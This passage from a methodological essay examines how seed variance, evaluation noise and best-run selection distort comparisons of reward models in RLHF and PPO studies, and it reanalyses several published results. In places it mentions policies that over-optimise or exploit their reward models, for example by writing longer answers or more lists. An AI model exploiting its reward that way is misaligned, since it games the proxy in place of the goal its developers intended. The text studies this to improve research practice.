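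The differences can be visible in the text. For the helpful assistant, Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds and counted how many answers contained lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data did, compared with roughly 50% for three of the five policies. The study reports no repeated PPO runs on the same reward model, so PPO's own randomness may have contributed. The experiments show that $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is not negligible, but they don't give its size relative to $\sigma_{\mathrm{PPO}}$.

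Other errors were common to all the reward models. Every policy in one group of Reddit summarisers learned to write much longer summaries, and the policy trained on the average of five reward models doubled the length of its summaries. Retraining the reward model with new seeds can't reveal this kind of problem, because each new model learns the same preference for length from the same data. Researchers would need preference data from other labellers or prompts to find out whether the result depends on the dataset.

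Afrin and Shihab found that even different reward models share many errors. Four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the study measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four.

### Test prompts as false repeats

A study may have only one policy per reward model but hundreds of test prompts. If researchers calculate an interval from the prompts alone and use it to support a claim about the training method, they are treating repeated measurements of one policy as independent training runs. Statisticians call this pseudo-replication. Afrin and Shihab describe evaluation prompts as "repeated measurements within a trained policy, not independent replications of training".

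In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five language models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three collections of text. They report one PPO result for each of the fifteen combinations of model and text collection, using a reward model to score responses to 200 prompts before and after PPO. On simple children's stories, the average reward of a 410-million-parameter model rose by 1.36 points, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 2.10. They state that the intervals come from the per-prompt rewards "rather than from repeated seeds", and describe them as a measure of reliability within each combination.

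The interval is reasonable for the policy they trained, which would probably still show a gain on more prompts of the same kind. But it doesn't show whether PPO would improve the model again with another seed, and the study is about whether PPO can train small models reliably.

The smallest significant gain was 0.27 points, for a 360-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.50. If repeated PPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.08 points, an interval that included this variation would reach zero. The gain of 1.36 points is safer, because its interval would reach zero only if the standard deviation were about 0.58 points.

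The pattern across the fifteen combinations is better evidence, because each has its own training run. Haque and colleagues propose that PPO helps only if the starting model is fluent, with a perplexity below 20. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Eight of the fifteen starting models met this condition, and all five gains above 0.2 points were among them. If the gains were distributed at random, all five would fall in this group about 2% of the time. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the threshold comes from the same results and several combinations share a base model.

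Treating prompts as repeats doesn't always make a result look more certain. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab compared two ways of choosing prompts for DPO training, with three seeds for each and 120 test prompts. The differences for the three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. A test on these three numbers gives $p = 0.25$, the lowest two-sided value it can give with three pairs. An earlier analysis that pooled all the prompts gave $p = 0.41$. Afrin and Shihab treat the seed-level result as the main one and conclude that the pilot shows neither a benefit nor equivalence.

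Saved checkpoints from one run can also be mistaken for repeats. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of pretraining, estimates noise from the variation among a run's last few checkpoints, because repeating large training runs costs too much. In PPO this estimate can miss the most important differences between runs. If a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, its late checkpoints will probably all do so, and their scores will be close.

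### Evaluation noise

Evaluation noise is the variation in the score of one fixed policy, and it can be large. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models on maths problems with 20 different sampling seeds and no new training. They report standard deviations between 5 and 15 points. One of their tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

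Sampling alone can't easily explain the upper end of that range. The standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't be higher than $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or 9.1 points. The figure of 15 may describe the gap between a model's best and worst scores. Either way, one pass through such a small test is too noisy for comparing similar policies. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains reported for several small models trained with reinforcement learning were within the range of scores the starting model produced by itself. They recommend averaging at least ten passes.

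Sampling more answers per problem reduces this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers per problem for each AIME score. Repeating the evaluation with three sampling seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Multiplying by $\sqrt{32}$ suggests that a single pass would have a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 points, which roughly matches the lower end of Hochlehnert and colleagues' range.

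Evaluation noise also makes training runs look further apart than they are, since the observed variance between runs is

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\mathrm{run}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{eval}}.$$

Researchers can estimate the second term by evaluating the same policies again. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this for small reinforcement learning agents in a grid world. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory and 37% for agents without one. Pass-or-fail verdicts were less reliable than scores. When the researchers replayed the saved agents with new sampling seeds, the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task changed for 8 of 30 runs.

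Evaluation noise can be zero while training runs still differ. If a policy always picks its most likely next token, repeating the evaluation should give the same answers. In *WinDOM*, three evaluations of one policy each gave exactly 278 correct answers out of 510, but three policies trained with different seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test. Without evaluation noise, a score is exact only for these 510 questions, and another 510 of the same kind would typically change it by about 2 points.

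Repeating the judging doesn't correct a bias in the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as judges. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of judge could determine which policy wins.

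### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose the true win rate of a training recipe is 60%, and policies from different runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher trains one policy and compares one response per prompt with a fixed alternative. For $p$ prompts, the standard error of the result as an estimate of the recipe's win rate is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{run}} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{p}}.$$

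| Prompts | Standard error from prompts alone | Standard error including the run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

With 200 prompts, leaving out the variation between runs makes little difference. With 20,000, the researcher would report a 95% interval of about ± 0.7 points, although the uncertainty about the recipe is closer to ± 4 points. Three runs with 2,000 separate prompts each would give a standard error of 1.3 points, which is lower than one run can reach with any number of prompts.

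*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), a study of models that search for matching items, resampled the 15,000 test queries for one training run and got a narrow interval, but the effect was in the opposite direction from the result over three training seeds.

An interval computed from prompts can be narrower or wider than the spread between runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard deviation between models was 0.87 points, and the standard error from the questions alone was about 0.55. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short text, the standard deviation between models was 0.21 points, and the standard error from the questions was about 0.47.

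The questions can contribute more noise than the seeds because all ten models answered the same ones. An unusually easy set raises every score, which makes the absolute score misleading but has little effect on the gaps between models. For the same reason, policies trained on different reward models should answer the same prompts. This removes much of the noise from the comparison, but not the differences between training runs.

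## Ranking reward models by the policies they produce

*RewardBench 2* trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting each policy from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. It also scored each reward model on a benchmark, which requires no policy training. Most of the benchmark's questions require the reward model to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would get 25% of these right.

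### Nine reward models within 1.2 points

Nine of the reward models suited the policy well. They came from the same model family, and their training data covered the kind of prompts that PPO used. The letters are only labels, and the last column shows each policy's average score over nine tasks.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| B | 67.9 | 60.4 |
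| C | 64.8 | 59.9 |
| D | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| E | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| F | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| G | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| H | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| I | 49.8 | 60.2 |

The best policy came from model H, which has the second-lowest benchmark score. The five reward models with benchmark scores of 60.0 or more produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.4. *RewardBench 2* does not report the number of PPO runs per reward model or the spread between seeds. Each PPO score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint found over a variety of hyperparameters.

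Suppose each score reflects one run, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation that repeats would show, including evaluation noise. For single runs to rank two reward models correctly 95% of the time, the true gap $\delta$ between them has to satisfy

$$\sigma \le \frac{\delta}{1.645\sqrt{2}} = 0.43\,\delta.$$

Most neighbours in the PPO ranking are 0.1 points apart. If that were the true gap, $\sigma$ would have to be 0.04 points or less, which is far below almost every spread that researchers have measured for language models.

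Even the gap of 1.2 points between the best and worst policies could be noise, because those two are the extremes of nine. Nine equally good reward models would produce a range of about $3\sigma$ on average, so a $\sigma$ of 0.4 is enough to explain the spread in the whole table. For a range of 1.2 points to be significant at the 5% level, $\sigma$ would have to be below 0.27.

The results contain some clues about $\sigma$. Models D and G have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of training passes. They may differ only in their seed, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Two of the other reward models also share a listed recipe, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Half the squared difference within a pair estimates the variance, so the two pairs together give

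$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.8^2}{2}+\frac{1.3^2}{2}\right)} = 0.76.$$

This includes the variation from retraining the reward model. Two pairs give a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.8 points. The nine scores in the table have a standard deviation of only 0.39, so the true figure for those models is probably nearer the low end. At 0.4, we would learn almost nothing from the order of the nine models.

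Choosing the best checkpoint may also have reduced the spread of the scores, because the highest of five equally noisy scores varies about two-thirds as much as a single score.

*RewardBench 2* also places little weight on the order, and describes PPO performance as saturating for all decent reward models, at about the level of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data (60.3). The results support this description better than they support any ranking. With a $\sigma$ of 0.4, the 95% interval for the difference between two single scores is ± 1.1 points, so large differences between these nine reward models are unlikely.

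### Gaps that single runs can show

The other eight reward models produced much larger gaps. The researchers made three of them deliberately bad by training them on flipped preferences, and the resulting policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The starting model scored 54.1, so PPO against the worst reward model lowered the score by 16 points. A different seed would not plausibly have raised that policy's score to 60.

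The remaining five reward models had high benchmark scores but didn't suit the policy. Three came from Llama 8B Instruct, which is outside the policy's line of fine-tuned models, and produced policies that scored between 54.5 and 56.4. The other two had the right base model, but their preference data covered different prompts, and they produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, at 72.9, improved the starting model by only 0.4 points.

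All five of these policies scored below all nine in the table. If the two groups were equally good, a complete separation in either direction would occur about once in 1,000 comparisons. The mean gap is 3.6 points, nearly five times the larger estimate of $\sigma$. The researchers also tried a weaker KL penalty with the mismatched reward models, and the gap remained.

This comparison holds up without repeated seeds partly because each side includes several reward models, each with its own policy. A claim about a single pair would be weaker. For example, the best mismatched policy is only 1.0 point below the worst matched one, and repeating the runs could reverse their order.

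### Four runs for each of two reward models

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* uses fewer reward models and more runs. Its training method adds a second objective to the usual preference loss. This objective makes the reward model's internal representation of an early token in a good solution similar to that of a later token in the same solution, and pushes the representations of good and bad solutions apart. It is meant to help the reward model recognise a promising solution before it is complete.

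The researchers trained one reward model with this method and one with the usual loss, both from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They then ran PPO four times against each and tested the policies on seven sets of maths problems. The table gives mean accuracy with 95% intervals.

| Test | Usual reward model | New reward model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 1.2 |
| MATH | 43.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 |
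| algebra222 | 65.8 ± 1.6 | 70.9 ± 1.7 | 5.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Asdiv | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 79.5 ± 0.5 | 2.1 |
| mawps | 91.6 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 2.0 |
| svamp | 78.5 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 2.7 |

The intervals don't overlap on any test. They may be too narrow, because the paper doesn't state whether their multiplier is 1.96 or 3.18, the t-distribution value for four runs. If the researchers used 1.96, the standard deviations between runs are about as large as the printed margins. Even then, a t-interval for the gap excludes zero on all seven tests. The widest of these intervals is on algebra222, where the gap is 5.1 ± 2.9 points.

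The result is therefore solid for these two reward models. But the paper draws a conclusion about the training method, and it lists only one seed for reward model training. If reward models trained with the same method led to mean GSM8K scores with a standard deviation above 0.43 points, the gap of 1.2 points would be unremarkable. The agreement across seven tests doesn't rule this out, because one reward model that turned out well by chance could raise all seven scores.

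The same computing budget could have included this variation. On one eight-GPU machine, training a reward model took 6 to 7 hours and a PPO run took 13 to 14. Training one reward model and running PPO four times therefore took about 60 hours, which is also enough to train three reward models and run PPO once with each.

The new reward model's advantage was larger in scoring solutions than in training a policy. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, was higher by about 0.05 on one of the two main tests and 0.09 on the other, while the policies gained 1.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy. One explanation the paper offers is that the preference data came from a different model, so the reward model had not learned from the policy's own mistakes.

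### A lead of 0.006

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) compared rewards using GRPO, so its evidence about PPO is indirect. The rewards were short programs, not learned reward models; one gave points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. A language model wrote 50 such programs over five rounds and received a ranking of the results so far after each round.

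They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy once with each program, always adding three basic rewards for correct answers and correct format. Then they combined the best programs into groups and trained a policy with each group. They ranked the policies by F1, which accounts for both wrong answers and answers the scoring code could not find.

The best group had an F1 of 0.795 and the runner-up 0.789. Ahmadi and colleagues then repeated the best group's run with two more seeds. Its three runs had a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.013, and the lowest scored 0.771, below the runner-up's only run. If the true gap were 0.006 and both groups had this spread, single runs would rank them wrongly 37% of the time. They call the comparison exploratory for this reason.

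They consider a coarser ordering robust. The basic rewards alone reached 0.609, the group with three added programs reached 0.738, and the five largest groups reached 0.782 to 0.795. They repeated only the top group, so we have to assume that the others vary about as much. Based on the top group's three runs, the 95% range for another run of the same recipe is

$$0.785 \pm 4.303 \times 0.013 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.785 \pm 0.065.$$

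The score of 0.609 is far outside this range, so the added programs almost certainly helped. But 0.738 is inside the range, and three seeds are too few to show that the three-program group is worse, even though all three of the top group's runs scored higher.

Answer format also explains much of that gap. Under strict rules for finding the answer, the three-program policy was right on 58.5% of questions and the top policy on 66.0%. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted answers in other formats, the figures were 67.7% and 67.3%. More runs under the strict rules would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have shown that it came mainly from formatting.

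Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether their search had found good programs or whether any five would have helped. They drew five of the 50 at random, and the resulting policy collapsed to an F1 of 0.047. They concluded that the gain came from the ranking behind the search, not from the number of rewards. However, this was a single draw, and it included one of the three programs that had failed badly when used alone. About 72% of random draws would contain none of those three. To find out how well a typical random group does, they would have had to draw several groups rather than retrain this one with new seeds.

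### Resampling the test questions

Ahmadi and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of test questions. The top policy's accuracy was 66.0%, with a 95% interval of 63.5% to 68.6%, based on 10,000 bootstrap samples of its results on 1,319 questions.

That interval describes a single policy. The three training runs had a mean accuracy of 64.6% and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which gives an interval of 60.4% to 68.8%. This second interval is wider, and its centre is lower because the first run happened to be the best of the three.

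The significance tests also apply only to the policies already trained. McNemar's test compares two policies on the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. It gave $p < 10^{-6}$ for the three-program policy against each of the largest groups' policies, which is strong evidence that it differs from them under the strict rules.

### Three runs against one

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used PPO itself to test whether a value model could provide the reward. In ordinary PPO on maths problems, a program checks each answer against the known solution, and the value model learns to predict the result. Li and colleagues froze a well-trained value model and used its prediction, right or wrong, as the reward for further training, which needs no known solutions.

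The experiment consisted of three runs of the new method and one of ordinary PPO, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter policy. The table shows each run's best score during training and its final score, as the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions.

| | AIME 2026, best | AIME 2026, end | AMC 2023, best | AMC 2023, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, run 1 | 24.6 | 20.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
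| New method, run 2 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| New method, run 3 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 71.6 |
| New method, mean ± SD | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 21.2 ± 2.2 | 76.6 ± 0.8 | 72.3 ± 0.8 |
| Ordinary PPO, one run | 25.0 | 21.7 | 78.1 | 71.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the new method performs on par with ordinary PPO. To check this, we need an interval for the difference between a mean of three runs and a single run. If both methods have the same spread, it is

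$$(\bar{x}_A - x_B) \pm 4.303\, s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+1} = (\bar{x}_A - x_B) \pm 4.97\,s.$$

With three runs on each side, the margin would be 2.27 pooled standard deviations, less than half as large. For the best AIME results the difference is 0.7 ± 5.0 points, and for AMC it is −1.5 ± 4.0. The two methods could be equally good, but either could also be several points better. The single PPO run also can't show how much PPO's results vary between runs, and that variation may differ from the other method's because ordinary PPO keeps training its value model.

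The three repeats had the same recorded seed settings, yet their final AIME scores ranged from 20.0% to 23.8%. Evaluation noise could explain the spread. AIME has only 30 problems, and with eight attempts at each, 3.8 points is a difference of nine correct answers out of 240 attempts.

Averaging over the whole run reduces this noise. Li and colleagues evaluated each policy every ten steps and report the mean of the first 30 evaluations over both competitions. By this measure, their runs with the new method scored 47.2% to 47.4%, and ordinary PPO scored 48.3%. That lead of about one point is several times the gap between repeats of the new method. With a shorter limit on answer length, the new method led by 47.6% to 46.6%, in one run of each. A second PPO run under each limit would have helped more than a fourth run of the new method.

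### When the less accurate reward model trains the better policy

A reward model that does well on a benchmark may produce a worse policy than its rival by chance or because of low reward variance, which can make even a perfectly accurate reward model train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues proved that such a model can be far slower than one that ranks nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order. In their example, the inaccurate model's accuracy is at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. A reward model that ranks the best answer first and reverses the order of all the others has exactly this accuracy. With 1,000 possible answers, it would rank 0.2% of pairs correctly.

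A small example shows how accuracy and learning speed can come apart. Suppose a policy gives answers X, Y and Z with equal probability, and their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0. Reward model A scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, so it gets X and Y the wrong way round. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable score $\theta_i$, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$. Policy gradient training without a KL penalty changes them at the rate

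$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. Reward model A gives the three answers almost the same reward, so the policy hardly changes. At the start of training, the true value of the policy's answers rises about 60 times faster with B than with A. Reward model B would eventually favour Y over X, but this costs at most 0.1, while learning to avoid Z is worth much more.

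Putting both reward models on a common scale doesn't always remove the problem, because a model's scores can vary widely across prompts but barely differ among the likely answers to each prompt.

The proofs assume exact gradients, so the difference in learning speed they describe doesn't depend on sampling or seeds and would remain after averaging over any number of runs. Repeated runs, such as the three per reward model in Razin and colleagues' experiments, can therefore help show whether a surprising ranking is due to chance or to low reward variance. The order should often change with new seeds if chance caused it, but persist if low reward variance did, at least until the slower policy has had time to catch up.

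Coste and colleagues asked whether a group of five reward models trains a better policy than one. As the reward, they tried the lowest of the five scores and the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. They report that, with PPO, these cautious methods always reduced over-optimisation and outperformed a single reward model. Their main PPO plot uses three seeds, but most of the others compare one run of each ensemble method with the average of five single-model policies.

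This uneven design is better than one run on each side. If every policy has the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between one policy and the mean of five has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 1.10\,\sigma,$$

compared with $1.41\,\sigma$ for two single policies. Adding more single reward models could only reduce it to $\sigma$, because the ensemble's one run contributes that much by itself. A gap of about $2.1\,\sigma$ is therefore needed before a one-seed plot can separate an ensemble from the single-model average at the 5% level. Over-optimisation can easily produce a gap of that size, since the gold reward of one policy may fall steeply while the other's stays level. The order of two ensemble methods that both avoid the fall is much less certain.

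### The best of ten equal reward models

Researchers who compare many reward models usually report the winner's score. That score tends to be too high, because a reward model is more likely to win if its runs were lucky. Suppose ten reward models are equally good and each gets one PPO run. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With three runs each, the averaged scores vary less, and this gap falls to $1.54/\sqrt{3} = 0.89$ single-run standard deviations.

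| Equal reward models | Winner's average advantage, 1 run each | 3 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $\sigma$ | 0.33 $\sigma$ |
| 5 | 1.16 $\sigma$ | 0.67 $\sigma$ |
| 10 | 1.54 $\sigma$ | 0.89 $\sigma$ |
| 20 | 1.87 $\sigma$ | 1.08 $\sigma$ |
| 50 | 2.25 $\sigma$ | 1.30 $\sigma$ |

If the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, is one point, someone who tries ten equally good reward models once each will typically report that the best one scored 1.5 points above the average. New runs with that model would, on average, show no improvement. Averaging several runs per model reduces this effect. With three runs each, the best of 20 equally good models looks about as good by chance as the best of five with one run each.

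Picking the best of ten reward models is also harder than ranking two. Suppose one of the ten is better than the other nine by one standard deviation of the run-to-run variation. It comes first 34% of the time with one run per model and 59% of the time with three. If only two models are compared, with the same gap, the better one comes first 76% of the time with one run each and 89% with three.

When the reward models really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true means. If both the true means and the noise follow bell curves, the share of an observed advantage that we should expect to remain in new runs is

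$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Statisticians call $R$ the reliability of the scores. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, half of the winner's lead over the average is real with one run per reward model, and three-quarters is real with three runs.

Ahmadi and colleagues chose their best single program from 50 after running each once. Its F1 was 0.787, and the next three scored 0.786, 0.783 and 0.779. If these four were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.013, the highest would be about 0.013 above their true mean. They also ranked the programs on the same test questions they used for the final results. A program could therefore rank first partly because its policy happened to suit those questions, and retraining with new seeds would not fully remove that advantage. The main figure for the best group, 0.795, has a similar bias because it is the highest score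 from three seeds, which average 0.785.

Choosing a checkpoint can have the same effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO averaged 22.1% on AIME over 30 evaluations, with a best score of 25.0%. The highest of 30 independent noisy scores is about two standard deviations above their mean, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points would be enough to explain this peak. The new method's three runs peaked at 25.7% on average, at steps 220, 30 and 270, but by the end they were back at 21.2%, the starting policy's score. A longer run also has more chances to reach a high peak, and two of these runs were 24 and 78 steps longer than the PPO run they were compared with.

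### Why noise weakens correlations

A good benchmark would save researchers the cost of PPO by predicting which reward models train good policies. *RewardBench 2* cites Wen, Lou and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) among work on whether accuracy predicts downstream performance at all. Studies of this kind calculate the correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores over a set of reward models. Noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true values, the expected result is roughly

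$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{R_{\text{benchmark}} \times R_{\text{policy}}},$$

where each $R$ is the reliability of one set of scores. This weakening is known as attenuation. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but makes the standard deviations larger.

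Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the benchmark has no noise. The observed correlation then depends on how the spread between runs compares with the true differences between reward models:

| Spread between runs | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5\,\tau$ | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| $\sigma = \tau$ | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| $\sigma = 2\,\tau$ | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

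A researcher might blame the benchmark for a correlation of 0.36 that results mainly from having only one policy run per reward model.

In *RewardBench 2*, the nine well-matched reward models have a correlation of −0.26 between benchmark score and PPO score (95% interval about −0.8 to 0.5). The observed PPO scores have a standard deviation of 0.39, so if $\sigma$ were 0.35, the true differences would have a standard deviation of only 0.17 and the reliability would be 0.2. Even a true correlation of 0.8 would then produce an observed correlation of about 0.36. We cannot tell from these data whether accuracy stops mattering above a certain level or still changes PPO scores by a few tenths of a point.

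Adding the three deliberately bad reward models to the nine raises the correlation to 0.88. The noise is the same, but the true differences are now much larger, so the reliability is close to 1. A single correlation can therefore depend more on which reward models the researchers included than on the benchmark. Here it shows that the benchmark can identify very bad reward models, but not whether the benchmark can rank good ones.

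For best-of-n selection from 16 responses, which involves no PPO, the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87 over 113 reward models. For the nine matched reward models it was 0.72, but it falls to 0.35 without the weakest of the nine. Best-of-n agrees better with the benchmark only partly because it is less noisy. The mismatched reward models did well at best-of-n and badly in PPO, and that difference is too large and consistent to come from seeds.

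Resampling the benchmark's prompts would do little to correct the PPO correlation. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six groups, and the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of roughly 1.4 points to each score. The nine reward models' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so $R_{\text{benchmark}}$ is about 0.94. Removing all error from the benchmark scores would strengthen the correlation by only about 3%. Almost all the attenuation comes from the policies, and resampling would not reduce it because each of the 10,000 resampled benchmarks would use the same nine PPO scores.

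## How to report repeated runs, and when one run is defensible

Readers could learn much more from the nine PPO scores in *RewardBench 2* if they knew how many runs each score came from and how far apart the final scores of those runs were. Researchers who repeat their runs already have this information and can report it in a few lines.

### What belongs in the results

The final score of every run is the most useful result to report. Three or five scores per reward model fit in one row of a table, and readers can use them to calculate any mean, interval or seed-by-seed comparison. Readers can also spot a collapsed run, which a mean and standard deviation may hide.

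Researchers should also report the number of runs and what the seed changed. Hsu and colleagues changed the order of training questions with each new seed, while Huang and colleagues produced a new fine-tuned model, a new reward model and a new PPO run. Without this detail, readers can't tell whether the spread applies to one reward model or to a whole training method.

A report should give each run's KL divergence beside its score. Suppose a policy trained on reward model A ends with a gold reward of 1.2 at a KL of 20, and one trained on B ends with 1.0 at a KL of 60. B may be the worse reward model, or its policy may have trained past its peak gold reward, and an earlier checkpoint might have scored higher than A's policy. A very high KL is also a warning sign of over-optimisation, as in Huang and colleagues' two failed runs.

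A column for response length is also useful. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three preference datasets. On one of them, a set of long answers to general questions, the proxy reward rose by 0.82 points, but only 2% of that gain remained when they compared answers of similar length.

Researchers should report failed runs along with their scores. They can restart a run that stopped because a GPU broke, since the breakdown has nothing to do with the reward model, but a run whose training collapsed is a result. Singhal and colleagues tested four ways of limiting response length on each of the three datasets, and in four of the twelve cases the reward did not rise during training. Their table has a dash for each of these four, so readers can see that training failed but not how badly.

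Researchers should choose checkpoints by the same rule for every reward model, and fix that rule before they see the results. *Decoupling Perception from Description* saved checkpoints every 50 steps and chose among them by a rolling average of the training reward, ignoring benchmark scores. That rule works when a program can check the answers. With a learned reward model, it could select the most over-optimised policy. Huang and colleagues' two broken policies, for example, had the highest training rewards. Safer choices for RLHF are a fixed number of steps, a fixed KL, or the score from a separate judge on prompts outside the final test.

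Unequal tuning can also make one method look better than an equally good one. Suppose reward models A and B are equally good and the settings make no difference. If a researcher tries 27 settings with A and 3 with B, then keeps the best run of each, A will lead by about 1.15 standard deviations on average, because the best of 27 random draws tends to beat the best of 3. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, reduced this problem by giving each algorithm the same amount of compute and planning a grid of three values for each of three settings.

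### One set of runs, four messages

Suppose three PPO runs using the same reward model produce policies that win 68%, 64% and 18% of their comparisons with the starting model, where 50% would be a tie.

| Summary | Win rate | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | PPO helped a lot |
| Median | 64% | PPO helped |
| Mean | 50% | PPO made no difference |
| Worst | 18% | PPO ruined the model |

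All four numbers are correct. The mean is the right one for a developer who will train once and must use the result. A developer who will train three policies and keep the best can use the best run's score, as long as the reported compute includes all three runs and the score comes from prompts that weren't used to choose the winner. The worst run matters most if a bad policy could do harm and nobody would catch it before release.

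The median hides occasional failures. If 30% of runs fail, at least one of three runs will fail 66% of the time, but the median will be a failed run only 22% of the time, and the best only 3%. An error bar on the mean doesn't help much here. The standard deviation of 27.8 points gives a 95% interval of 50 ± 69, which is wider than the whole range of possible win rates. Listing all three scores is the clearest summary.

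### Best seed, best checkpoint and error bands

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) reported the best of three PPO runs. They wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs to outperform the examples they learned from. They copied the demonstrator's behaviour, added increasing amounts of random noise to the copy, and trained a reward function to prefer the less noisy attempts. They then ran PPO against this reward with three seeds and chose the policy with the highest true score, averaged over 20 trials. The standard deviations in their table seem to measure variation across those 20 trials, not across the three seeds.

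With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On HalfCheetah, Brown and colleagues' best policy scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. If their runs varied as much as Henderson and colleagues' PPO runs on that robot, where the standard deviation was 33% of the average, a typical run would have scored about 760, still four times the demonstrator's score. The choice of seed therefore doesn't undermine the main claim.

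Reporting the best seed is riskier when comparing two methods, because it favours the less stable one. If both have the same mean but their standard deviations are 1 and 3 points, the second method's best of three seeds will score 1.7 points higher on average.

In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots and compared these with rewards written by experts. They ran PPO five times on each final program, took the highest success among ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each run, and reported the mean of the five maxima. This mean includes every seed, so a bad seed lowers it, and every method had the same ten chances at a lucky checkpoint. The PPO settings suited the experts' rewards, which if anything put GPT-4's programs at a disadvantage, but the programs still outperformed the experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks.

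This rule would be less suitable for RLHF. A policy that succeeds and later collapses keeps its score from before the collapse. In a simulator that is reasonable, because the developer can measure success at any time and stop at the peak. A developer training against a learned reward model sees only the proxy reward and can miss the peak.

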